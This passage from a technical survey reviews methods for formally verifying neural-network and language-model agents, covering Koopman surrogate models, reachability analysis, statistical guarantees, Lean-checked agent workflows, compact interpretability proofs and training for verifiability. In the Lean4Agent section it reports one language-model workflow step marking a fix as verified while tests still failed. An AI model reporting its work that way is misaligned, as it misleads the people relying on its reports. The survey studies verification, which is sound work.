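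We cannot use the average error for e either. Suppose the surrogate is exact in 99% of states and wrong by 1 in the rest, for an average error of 0.01. If the agent settles in the states where the surrogate is wrong, the error is 1 at every step. With L = 0.9, the gap can then approach 10, instead of the 0.1 calculated from the average error. To bound e from samples, we need to know how fast the error can vary. If it changes by at most M per unit of distance, and every state in the region lies within r of a sample, then e is at most the largest sampled error plus Mr.

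Both assumptions hold only inside the region, so we must also prove that the true state stays there. The bound on the true state already assumes this, so we avoid circularity by proceeding one step at a time. At step k, we compute the surrogate's reachable set and enlarge it by the bound on d(k). If the enlarged set lies inside the region, so does the true state, and the bound then also holds for step k+1.

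### Reachable sets from a Koopman model

A Koopman surrogate moves linearly, but its lifted starting states satisfy a nonlinear equation. Bak and colleagues therefore write the safety question as a search for a starting state x₀ that meets four constraints:

1. x₀ lies in the starting set.
2. y = g(x₀), where g is the lift.
3. y_t = K_t y, where the matrix K_t advances the lifted state by a time t.
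4. The state read off from y_t is unsafe.

If the starting and unsafe sets have flat sides, only the second constraint is nonlinear. A general solver such as dReal can handle all the constraints, but slowly. Bak and colleagues save time by moving the unsafe set back to the start, which is easy because the motion is linear.

Suppose states with x₂ ≥ 0.3 are unsafe in the earlier system x₁′ = 0.9x₁, x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₁². After two steps, the second coordinate is 0.25x₂ + 0.393x₁², where x₁ and x₂ are the starting values. If x₂ starts at 0 and x₁ starts between −0.8 and 0.8, this is at most 0.252, so no starting point in that set leads to an unsafe state at the second step. When such a check is inconclusive, the algorithm splits the starting set into smaller boxes and tries again. It calls dReal only if some boxes remain undecided.

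Bak and colleagues compared this algorithm with Flow\*, an established tool for nonlinear reachability. The times below cover three positions of the unsafe region for each system.

| System | State variables | Observables | Flow\* | Koopman method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 4 | 131 | 251–1,665 s | 0.6–54 s |
| Biological model | 7 | 104 | 239–261 s | 0.6–179 s |
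| Steam governor | 3 | 71 | 61–285 s | 19–183 s |
| Rössler attractor | 3 | 70 | 55–78 s | 3.5–9.5 s |

The Koopman method was 440 times faster than Flow\* in the best case and three times slower in the worst. Another tool, dReach, finished none of the problems within two hours. For the oscillators and the biological model, the Koopman method was fastest when the unsafe region was farthest away, because rough bounds then sufficed. For the other two systems, it was fastest when the region was nearest. For the Rössler attractor, Bak and colleagues suggest that the search could stop earlier because it reached an unsafe state sooner.

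However, Flow\* works from the true equations, so its result applies to them. The Koopman method used only simulated runs, and its result applies only to the fitted model at the sampled instants. Bak and colleagues measured that model's error on runs from the corners and centers of the starting sets. For the Rössler attractor, the error reached 0.41, while all the unsafe boundaries they tested for that system lie within a range of 0.5. An error that large in the relevant variable could reverse the safety verdict. Bak and colleagues do not expect guaranteed error bounds for systems known only from data, although they think statistical bounds may be possible.

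### Ruling out a collision by comparing arrival times

Ding and Deka (2024), in *Time-to-reach Bounds for Verification of Dynamical Systems Using the Koopman Spectrum*, avoid computing reachable sets. In continuous time, an eigenfunction ψ with eigenvalue λ changes by a factor of e^(λt) in time t, so we can use the ranges of ψ over the starting and target sets to calculate when a trajectory could get from one to the other.

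In the simplest example, two variables both decay according to dx/dt = −x, and both start between 6 and 7. The target requires x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 4 and 5. x₁ takes at least ln(6/2) = 1.10 time units to enter its range, but x₂ leaves its range after at most ln(7/4) = 0.56. No trajectory can satisfy both conditions at once, so the target is unreachable even with no time limit.

In general, each eigenfunction gives an interval of possible arrival times, and complex eigenfunctions also give repeating windows. If these have no time in common, the target is unreachable. If they all share a time, the result is inconclusive, because each is only a necessary condition for arrival.

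Ding and Deka applied the method to a cart-pole with four state variables and a linear controller. With a wall at position 1.3, the possible collision times ran from 0.16 to 0.96, and a simulation showed a collision. With the wall at 1.7, the method found no possible collision time. Because this example has a single starting state, one long simulation would be nearly as informative. A harder test had 16 variables, the positions of eight agents moving towards a common point from separate starting boxes. The method ruled out entry into two unsafe regions. Finding the eigenfunctions took up to 59 seconds, and comparing the intervals took 0.03 seconds. In both examples, they computed the eigenfunctions numerically from known equations, so the conclusions depend on the accuracy of that computation.

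### Guarantees with a probability attached

When nobody can bound e everywhere, one can settle for a margin that holds with a stated probability. Nath and colleagues do this for Koopman models of robots. They run the robot from random starts and compare each run with the model's prediction. Each run receives one score, its largest error over all time steps and variables, after scaling each error by the size typical of that step and variable. With K runs and a permitted failure rate δ, the threshold is the score in position

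⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. With 100 runs and δ = 0.01, this is position 100, so the margin rests on the single worst run. With fewer than 99 runs, the rule gives an infinite margin. Finally, they widen the model's reachable sets by the threshold, converted back to the original units.

| System | State variables | Time steps | Promised coverage | Observed coverage | Computing time |
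|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.3 s |
| Quadcopter in a plane | 6 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Hopping robot | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% | 11 s |
| Swimming robot | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 21 s |

For the 12-variable quadcopter, an earlier method from the same group, which bounds the nonlinear functions directly, took 2,153 seconds and produced larger sets. If the reported log-volumes use natural logarithms, the new sets are about a third as wide per variable. The older method gives deterministic bounds, though, so part of this gain comes from the new method's weaker guarantee. The swimmer's sets are loose, typically about 3.2 wide per variable in the simulator's units, so they can contain nearly every run without ruling out much.

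In the hopper and swimmer tests, a trained neural policy only planned the reference paths, and a linear controller in the lifted coordinates steered the robot along them. The guarantee covers that linear controller and would not apply if the neural policy steered the robot directly.

The probability also depends on new runs being drawn in the same way as the calibration runs. Here that means the same planner, robot and surroundings, and random starts within the same small boxes. Retraining the policy, changing the floor's friction or letting an adversary choose the start violates this condition. If 10% of runs after an update were of a new kind that always leaves the predicted sets, coverage would fall from 99% to about 89%, but the old calculation would still give 99%.

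Ding and Deka (2025), in *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty*, extend the arrival-time method to eigenfunctions learned from data. They assume independent samples and a known limit M on how fast the logarithm and the angle of each learned eigenfunction can change. To find an eigenfunction's range over a set to within ε, the number of samples must grow in proportion to

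(2M/ε)ⁿ

where n is the number of state variables. For sets of volume 1, with M = 1, ε = 0.1 and a 1% risk of failure, their formula requires about 850 samples for two variables and more than 10²² for 16.

Their test systems had two or three variables. In the two-variable tests, all 1,000 trials in each setting stayed within the predicted error. On the Rössler attractor, the method found no time at which the system could reach a target, while a standard reachable-set calculation with 73 observables was inconclusive.

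Several premises would be hard to meet for an unfamiliar agent. Ding and Deka obtained M by scaling up a sampled value, so it was an estimate, not a proved limit. Their error bound also requires the worst error of each learned eigenfunction. They could calculate this in the two-variable tests because they had accurate eigenfunctions for comparison, which an unknown system would lack. They leave errors in the eigenvalues to future work. On the Duffing oscillator, polynomials of degree 8 sometimes gave better bounds than those of higher degree. They explain that residual DMD reduces the average error, whereas the arrival times depend on the worst error.

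### Verifying the network itself

Another option is to keep the trained network and approximate it piece by piece, with a proved error bound for each piece. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. The aircraft's state has two variables, its distance from the center line and its heading. Since nobody can list all possible images, a second network generates a small image from the state and two extra inputs that represent changing conditions. The guarantee therefore covers the controller combined with this image generator, and it would apply to a real aircraft only if the generated images represent the real ones.

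They divide the states into 16,384 cells and proceed as follows.

1. Simulate short runs from a cell to estimate where the aircraft goes in one time step, and enlarge that region as a precaution.
2. Fit a linear formula to the network's output in the region, and use the largest differences found as an error margin.
3. Compute the reachable set for the formula plus the margin.
4. If this set leaves the region at any moment during the step, enlarge the region and repeat.
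5. Record which cells the aircraft can enter next.

The result is a finite graph of cells that covers runs of any length. For a controller that acts continuously, the graph showed that the aircraft stays on the runway starting from 84% of the cells. A version of the method for controllers that update at fixed intervals gave 90% at one update per second, 76% at ten and zero at a hundred. Each update adds approximation error, so more frequent updates let more error accumulate, even though they normally improve control.

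The error margins came from samples, so ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm them with two verification tools for neural networks. For about 80% of the cells, the tools ran out of time or failed. The tools confirmed most of the remaining margins, but in a few cells they found errors about 5% larger than the margin. Widening every margin by 10% reduced the verified share only slightly, to 83%. That figure is a sound guarantee for the combined network only if the wider margins also hold in the cells the tools could not check. Polynomials could replace the linear formulas, but their errors would need the same proof.

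The taxiing controller has no memory, but verifying a recurrent policy also requires knowing which hidden states can occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) shows that calculating the exact share of these hidden states that leads to a forbidden action is #P-hard. An efficient exact method is therefore unlikely to exist, so the paper estimates the share instead.

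During training, they record which hidden states occur in which situations and train a classifier to recognize these pairs. For a chosen situation, they draw random hidden vectors, discard those that the classifier rejects, and count how many of the rest make the policy choose the forbidden action. The sampling error depends only on the number of vectors kept, not on the size of the memory. About 26,500 kept vectors are enough for a margin of one percentage point with 99% confidence. The classifier's error adds to this margin.

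| Task | Memory units | Exact calculation | Estimate with classifier | Total error margin | Estimate without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 1.4% in 223 s | 1.4% in 0.03 s | 1.0 points | 23.9% |
| 8×8 grid | 8 | 13.0% in 1,051 s | 13.4% in 0.02 s | 1.1 points | 21.2% |
| 16×16 grid | 12 | Unfinished after 45 minutes | 0.8% in 0.02 s | 2.6 points | 4.9% |
| Two agents pushing a box, 20×20 grid | 32 | Not applicable | 1.7% in 0.05 s | 2.1 points | Not reported |

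The last column shows why the choice of hidden states matters. Most random vectors correspond to no history the agent could have had, and they produce many false alarms. On the two largest tasks, however, the margin exceeds the estimate, so the true share could be zero or several times higher.

The classifier is the weak point of the guarantee. Marzari and Marchesini describe the possible hidden states as a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all vectors. A random vector would almost never land on such a surface, yet the classifier accepted about 13% of random vectors on the 4×4 grid. The estimate therefore covers the vectors that the classifier treats as possible, and the margin assumes that the classifier is as accurate on random vectors as on recorded pairs. For the 4×4 grid, an exact list of possible hidden states gave nearly the same answer, which is reassuring, but no such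 check was available for the larger tasks. The method also depends on the histories seen in training, and it concerns single decisions in chosen situations, not whole runs.

### When recovering variables would help

Using a surrogate still requires analyzing the network, because bounding the gap between the two at every state is itself a network verification problem. But the verifier only has to compare the network with the surrogate over one step, and can then follow the simpler surrogate over the remaining steps. This saves work if the task is long, the one-step comparison is feasible and L is below 1 or only slightly above it. The taxiing example shows that even the one-step comparison can be too hard for current tools.

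The choice of variables determines whether the bound is useful, because everything the surrogate leaves out counts towards e. The earlier example was the system x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂, x₂′ = 0.1x₁ + 0.8x₂, with both variables between −1 and 1. If we keep only x₁ and model it as x₁′ = 0.5x₁, the omitted term can be as large as 0.4. With L = 0.5, the gap can reach 0.8, so the bound is nearly useless for a variable that never exceeds 1. The combination p = x₁ + 4x₂ is also a single variable, but it follows p′ = 0.9p exactly, so its e is zero and its model supports a useful proof.

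Recovered variables would also help to state a rule about what the agent keeps in memory, such as whether it has registered an instruction to stop. A rule about the pole's angle can be stated without them.

Recovery adds little for small networks, since Gu and colleagues, and Zhang and Xu, obtained their guarantees without it. It is also unnecessary where one can replace the network with a polynomial or a finite controller like those Carr and colleagues model-checked. All the Koopman studies in this section used physical variables such as positions and velocities, so none of them proved anything about variables recovered from a network's activations.

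### What Lean proofs establish about language-model agents

For language-model agents, existing formal proofs concern the workflow around the model. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A workflow is a graph of steps, such as "find the cause of the bug", "write a fix" and "verify the fix". Each step has an instruction for the model and lists of the variables the step reads and writes.

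The first layer checks structure, such as whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written. The second layer gives each step preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends. Lean then checks that every step's preconditions follow from the postconditions of earlier steps. The proof assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the postconditions (an assumption called *LLMExec*).

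These checks find real design errors. In one workflow, the step that verified a fix needed evidence from an earlier step, but its settings gave the model no access to the earlier conversation. Another workflow judged the options of a multiple-choice question one after another in the same conversation, so earlier judgments could influence later ones.

Wang and colleagues had a language model write 40 workflows, then selected three that passed the checks and three that failed for each of two benchmarks. They ran the selected workflows with five language models. On 50 hard software problems, workflows that passed the checks had an average solve rate of 58%, compared with 43% for those that failed. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. With only three workflows in each group, some of the difference may come from the particular workflows selected.

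In the same results, workflows with a valid proof still failed on about 42% of the software problems. The assumption covers each step separately, and small failure rates add up. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the workflow succeeds only about 60% of the time. The postconditions may also be too weak to guarantee a correct answer, even if every step satisfies them.

A language model translates the written instructions into these conditions. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, most of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting the errors changed none of the verdicts.

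A third layer checks whether the assumption held in a particular run. Lean tests the conditions with exact definitions, ordinary programs test others (such as whether a web address works), and a language model judges the rest. In one failed run, this layer identified a step that had marked a fix as verified while tests were still failing. Another model then rewrote that step's instruction, and the next attempt succeeded. Across the software problems, revising workflows and trying again raised the success rate from 57% to 64%. The comparison did not include a second attempt with the original workflow, so some of that gain probably comes from the extra attempt and the test results. A run-time check like this can locate a failure, but it guarantees nothing about the next run.

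Wang and colleagues also cite systems that check individual tool calls against formal rules. Such a check can provide a guarantee without a model of the network. If every email must pass through a program that blocks attachments from a certain folder, a proof about that program holds whatever the language model writes. But to enforce "never send a private file to a stranger", the program would need definitions of "private" and "stranger" that it can compute from the call.

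## How cost grows with size, and training agents to be easier to verify

Most of the methods so far need little computation on a system with two or three variables. A trained network can have thousands, and the computation needed for some steps grows far faster than the number of variables.

### Counting terms and cells

A polynomial library of degree d in n variables contains the constant term and every product of up to d variables, with repeats allowed. It has C(n+d, d) terms, the number of ways to choose d items from n+d.

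| Variables to model | n | d | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pole-balancer's memory, if it reduced to two numbers | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| A cart-pole's physical state | 4 | 3 | 35 |
| The pole-balancer's full memory | 16 | 3 | 969 |
| A rank-50 model of the odour trackers | 50 | 3 | 23,426 |
| The residual-stream vector of Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 2 | About 2.1 million |

Each variable's equation needs one coefficient per term. In the last row that makes 4.3 billion coefficients, more than the network has parameters.

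The fit also needs at least as many recorded transitions as terms for least squares to have a unique solution, and about ten per term to keep the error from noise small. One run of the pole-balancer supplies 199 transitions, so 969 terms require at least five runs, and in practice many more, because successive states are so similar. Kayal and Dashti had 3,600 transitions per subject for Qwen2.5-3B, and a quadratic library would need nearly 600 times as many just for a unique solution. If the true law has only a few terms, sparse regression can in theory find them with much less data, but only when the candidate terms are not strongly correlated, and activations usually are strongly correlated.

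The number of cells in a grid grows even faster. With ten cells per variable, n variables give 10ⁿ cells, which is 10,000 for the cart-pole and 10¹⁸ for the 18 numbers in the pole-balancer's closed loop. A verifier checking a million cells per second would need about 32,000 years to cover the pole-balancer's grid. The taxiing aircraft's grid has 16,384 cells because each of its two variables is divided into 128. The same resolution in four variables would require about 268 million cells.

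Reduction therefore has to come before building the library or the grid. The proof still involves the full network, though, because a verifier must bound the gap between it and the surrogate. Some verifiers avoid a grid by pushing a whole set of states through the network at once. The computation they need grows much more slowly with size, but their bounds become looser with each nonlinear layer. Ideally, a verifier would use knowledge of how the network works to shorten the full-size check.

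### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on a very small transformer that has to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network has one attention head and vectors of 32 entries. They trained it from 151 random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

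In these networks, the attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number rises by one, then copies what it attends to. For the input 10, 9, 9, 9, the 10 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 9s combined.

Each proof combines a theorem with a record of a calculation on the trained weights. The theorem states that, for any network of this design, the calculation never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. For any part of the network that the explanation leaves out, the calculation uses the worst effect that part could have on accuracy.

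| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider numbers only in pairs | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method relies on a theorem that if this type of network is right on the relevant inputs with three different numbers, it is also right on those with four. Using the theorem makes the proof four million times shorter and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

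To illustrate the trick in the third method, suppose we want the minimum of f + g, where f = −y, g = y + z, y is 0 or 10, and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Minimizing f and g separately gives −10 and −0.1, a total of −10.1, which is too low because the two minima use different values of y. If we first move the average of g over z, which is y, to f, the minima become 0 and −0.1, which add up to the true minimum. Choosing this split requires knowing that g depends mostly on y. In the third method, using that knowledge doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

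Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. At a fixed length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Even the best versions of several further approximations lowered the guaranteed accuracy to between 28% and 68% without reducing the number of operations at this size.

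The main obstacle was small errors with no known structure. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes it almost perfectly. Approximating the whole table by that pattern causes little error, but approximating each matrix separately and assuming the worst combination of errors gives a bound orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee worthless.

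The same thing happens in any large sum. If 2,048 terms are each off by 0.01 in a random direction, the total is typically off by about 0.45, but a proof that doesn't show why the errors cancel must allow for 20.5. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation, and they suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Such guarantees would be much less useful to anyone who wants to rule out rare failures. Even the 95.3% guarantee concerns an average over uniformly random inputs, whereas an agent's inputs depend partly on its own actions.

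### From toy tasks to single layers

Later work has used proofs to judge explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe how two research groups published incompatible accounts of how networks carry out the same algebraic task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a third account and supports it by showing that it yields shorter proofs of tighter bounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising approach to explanation in general, though Jaburi helped with one of the proofs in the original paper.

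*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the idea to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the feed-forward parts of a transformer. Checking n inputs one at a time takes about n × (number of weights) operations, and the aim is to reduce this to n + (number of weights). For 10,000 inputs and 65,536 weights, that would mean about 76,000 operations instead of 655 million.

All these proofs needed an explanation worked out by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single learned set of features. The proof bounds the reconstruction error one layer at a time. Each layer can amplify the error from earlier layers and adds some of its own, much as a surrogate's error grows over time steps. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the bound is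 informative within an MLP layer but too loose to be useful for the whole model.

Much of the added error comes from features that feed into the same neuron. Penalizing this overlap during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of the middle layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's usual performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty makes the surrogate easier to analyze but does not change the language model itself.

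Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the gap between surrogate and network directly. Their surrogates include sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. For a given sentence, they replaced words with synonyms, recorded the resulting vectors at one layer of GPT-2, and drew a box around them. A verifier then bounded the surrogate's error for every vector in the box, in a median time of 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The time grows with the number of features times the square of the vector's length, so doubling both makes it eight times longer, but this is still much slower growth than 10ⁿ.

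The bounds were mostly disappointing. At layer 1, the typical guaranteed error was below 1 in every coordinate, about the size of the changes that rewording caused in the network's own activations. The bounds were much worse at later layers. A search for bad cases found that actual errors also grew at these layers, so a loose verifier does not fully explain the worse bounds. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to keep its reachable sets small cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

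Each of these results covers one layer. To join them into a proof about the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 their boxes are about five times too small.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares proof with testing on samples as ways to find circuits in small image-recognition networks. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces the network's output when the remaining components are set to zero. One search accepted a circuit if it agreed with the network on sampled images. The other required a verifier to prove agreement for all small changes to those images. Only 10% to 47% of the circuits found by sampling stayed faithful under such changes, while all the proved circuits did, by construction. The proved circuits were only slightly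 larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

### How far each step has been taken

The table gives the largest example of each step among the works discussed so far. Larger ones may exist.

| Step | Inside a network | Agent in a loop with its environment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | Language models with up to 70 billion parameters, reduced to 40 coordinates (Carson and Reisizadeh) | Recurrent odour trackers, rank-50 models (Huang and colleagues) |
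| Intervention that tests the model | GPT-2-large, about 770 million parameters, 32 coordinates (Nettasinghe and Joseph) | Small recurrent agents in tasks with a known hidden state (Allchin) |
| Statistical guarantee | Single decisions of policies with 32 memory units (Marzari and Marchesini) | Swimming robot with 28 physical variables and a linear controller (Nath and colleagues) |
| Sound proof | Single layers of Llama 3.2 1B, vectors of 2,048 entries (Ladner and Althoff) | Pole-balancer with 18 numbers (Gu and colleagues); extracted finite controller with up to 1.44 million joint states (Carr and colleagues) |

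The widest gap is between the first row and the last. Researchers have fitted models to entire language models, while sound proofs have covered only single layers or agents with a handful of variables. Fitting works on larger systems partly because a fitted model can leave things out. Carson and Reisizadeh's 40 coordinates capture about half the variance, and a proof would have to bound the effect of the other half.

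No system appears in all four rows. The 70-billion-parameter models have no sound bound on the fitted law's error, and Gu and colleagues proved their result without fitting a reduced model. (The table leaves out Harrasse and colleagues' pushes on larger models, which lacked a random control.)

### Training for linear dynamics

Developers could train agents to have simple dynamics from the start, rather than accept whatever dynamics ordinary training produces. How much this helps depends largely on which part becomes simple.

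Rozwood, Mehrez and colleagues (2024), in *Koopman-Assisted Reinforcement Learning*, simplify the forecast of future reward. Many learning algorithms estimate a value function V(x), the total reward an agent can expect from state x, with later rewards counting for less. For a fixed policy it satisfies

V(x) = r(x) + γ V(x′)

where r is the immediate reward, x′ the next state and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. V is an observable, so V(x′) is just the Koopman operator applied to V. With a good dictionary, a matrix can advance V even when the system is nonlinear. Suppose x′ = 0.9x and the reward is −x². Then x² shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per step, and V(x) = −x²/(1 − 0.81γ), or about −5x² for γ = 0.99.

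When the agent can choose its actions, the matrix depends on the action. Rozwood and colleagues tested two algorithms built on this idea on a linear system, the Lorenz system, fluid flow past a cylinder, and a randomly disturbed particle in a landscape with two valleys. They report performance comparable to the best standard methods. The dictionary has to suit the system, because an inaccurate model misleads the learning. The polynomial counts above also apply to the dictionary. The policy need not be linear, and the paper's stated contributions do not include a proof about any trained agent.

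*KIPPO* (Cozma, Harris and Qi, 2025) simplifies the state that the policy receives. An encoder turns the physical state into two to four times as many coordinates, and training encourages these coordinates to follow a linear law over 8 to 32 steps, with the action as input. The policy learns from the encoded state with ordinary PPO. The table shows average final rewards over four training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

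| Task | PPO | KIPPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 898 (42) | 998 (4) | 11% |
| Lunar lander | 208 (12) | 281 (8) | 35% |
| Hopper | 2,315 (227) | 2,521 (100) | 9% |
| Bipedal walker | 235 (19) | 256 (14) | 9% |
| Walker2d | 3,127 (450) | 3,326 (288) | 6% |
| Half-cheetah | 1,928 (1,031) | 3,089 (1,203) | 60% |

Performance improved on every task, and the spread between runs fell by 27% to 91% on five of them but rose by 17% on the half-cheetah. With four runs each, only the pendulum and lunar-lander gains are clearly larger than chance variation. The 60% gain is about 1.5 times its standard error. Still, the results give no sign that simpler coordinates make an agent worse, and training took only about 15% longer.

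The benefit for a verifier is limited. Cozma and colleagues impose linearity as a soft penalty, and only along the paths the current policy takes. They report smaller benefits in tasks with collisions and other abrupt changes. The policy is still a nonlinear network, so the closed loop isn't linear even if the encoded environment is. Cozma and colleagues also didn't compute reachable sets or prove error bounds.

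### Training with a verifier in the loop

A more direct approach adds the verifier's result to the training objective. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) does this with CROWN, a fast verifier that bounds each nonlinear function above and below with straight lines.

One common type of neuron outputs its input x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. If x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the verifier's upper line is (x + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. If x can only lie between 0.2 and 1, the output is always x, so the bound is exact. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically but differ greatly in how tightly a fast verifier can bound them.

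In each round of training, CROWN computes a box for each time step that contains every state the system can reach at that step. The loss penalizes boxes that are far from the goal, overlap an obstacle or have a large volume. The edges of the boxes vary smoothly enough with the network's weights that training can adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

In the first test, a simulated vehicle with three state variables had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. A linear policy did so in every sampled run, but the boxes bounding its possible states touched an obstacle, so the check was inconclusive. A small neural policy was easier to prove safe, despite being more complex. It also reached the goal, and its boxes stayed clear of the obstacles for all 24 steps. Given the vehicle's equations, this guarantees that the policy avoids both obstacles during those steps from every start in a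 small declared range.

Chaudhury and colleagues then trained two policies that differed in how heavily the loss penalized volume. The vehicles followed nearly the same paths, but the heavier penalty gave much tighter boxes. In another test, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle can never leave the earlier box, although the box was about 5.5 units long and the goal region only 1. The largest test used a quadrotor with six state variables, and its boxes avoided both obstacles for 20 steps.

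These are the only formal guarantees among the three approaches. The penalties are soft, so a training run may still end with a policy that fails the check. Success in the tests meant reaching the goal, with no outside reward, so the tests don't show how much performance would be lost on a harder task.

The policies in these three studies have no memory and act only on the current physical state. Their training simplifies either the environment's coordinates or the reachable sets of physical variables, not a hidden state. Gu and colleagues' stability constraint comes closer to simplifying a hidden state because it also covers the policy's memory. Training could also penalize the reachable sets of a recurrent policy's memory, but for the pole-balancer, the verifier would then have to bound 18 numbers instead of 2 at every time step, in every round of training.
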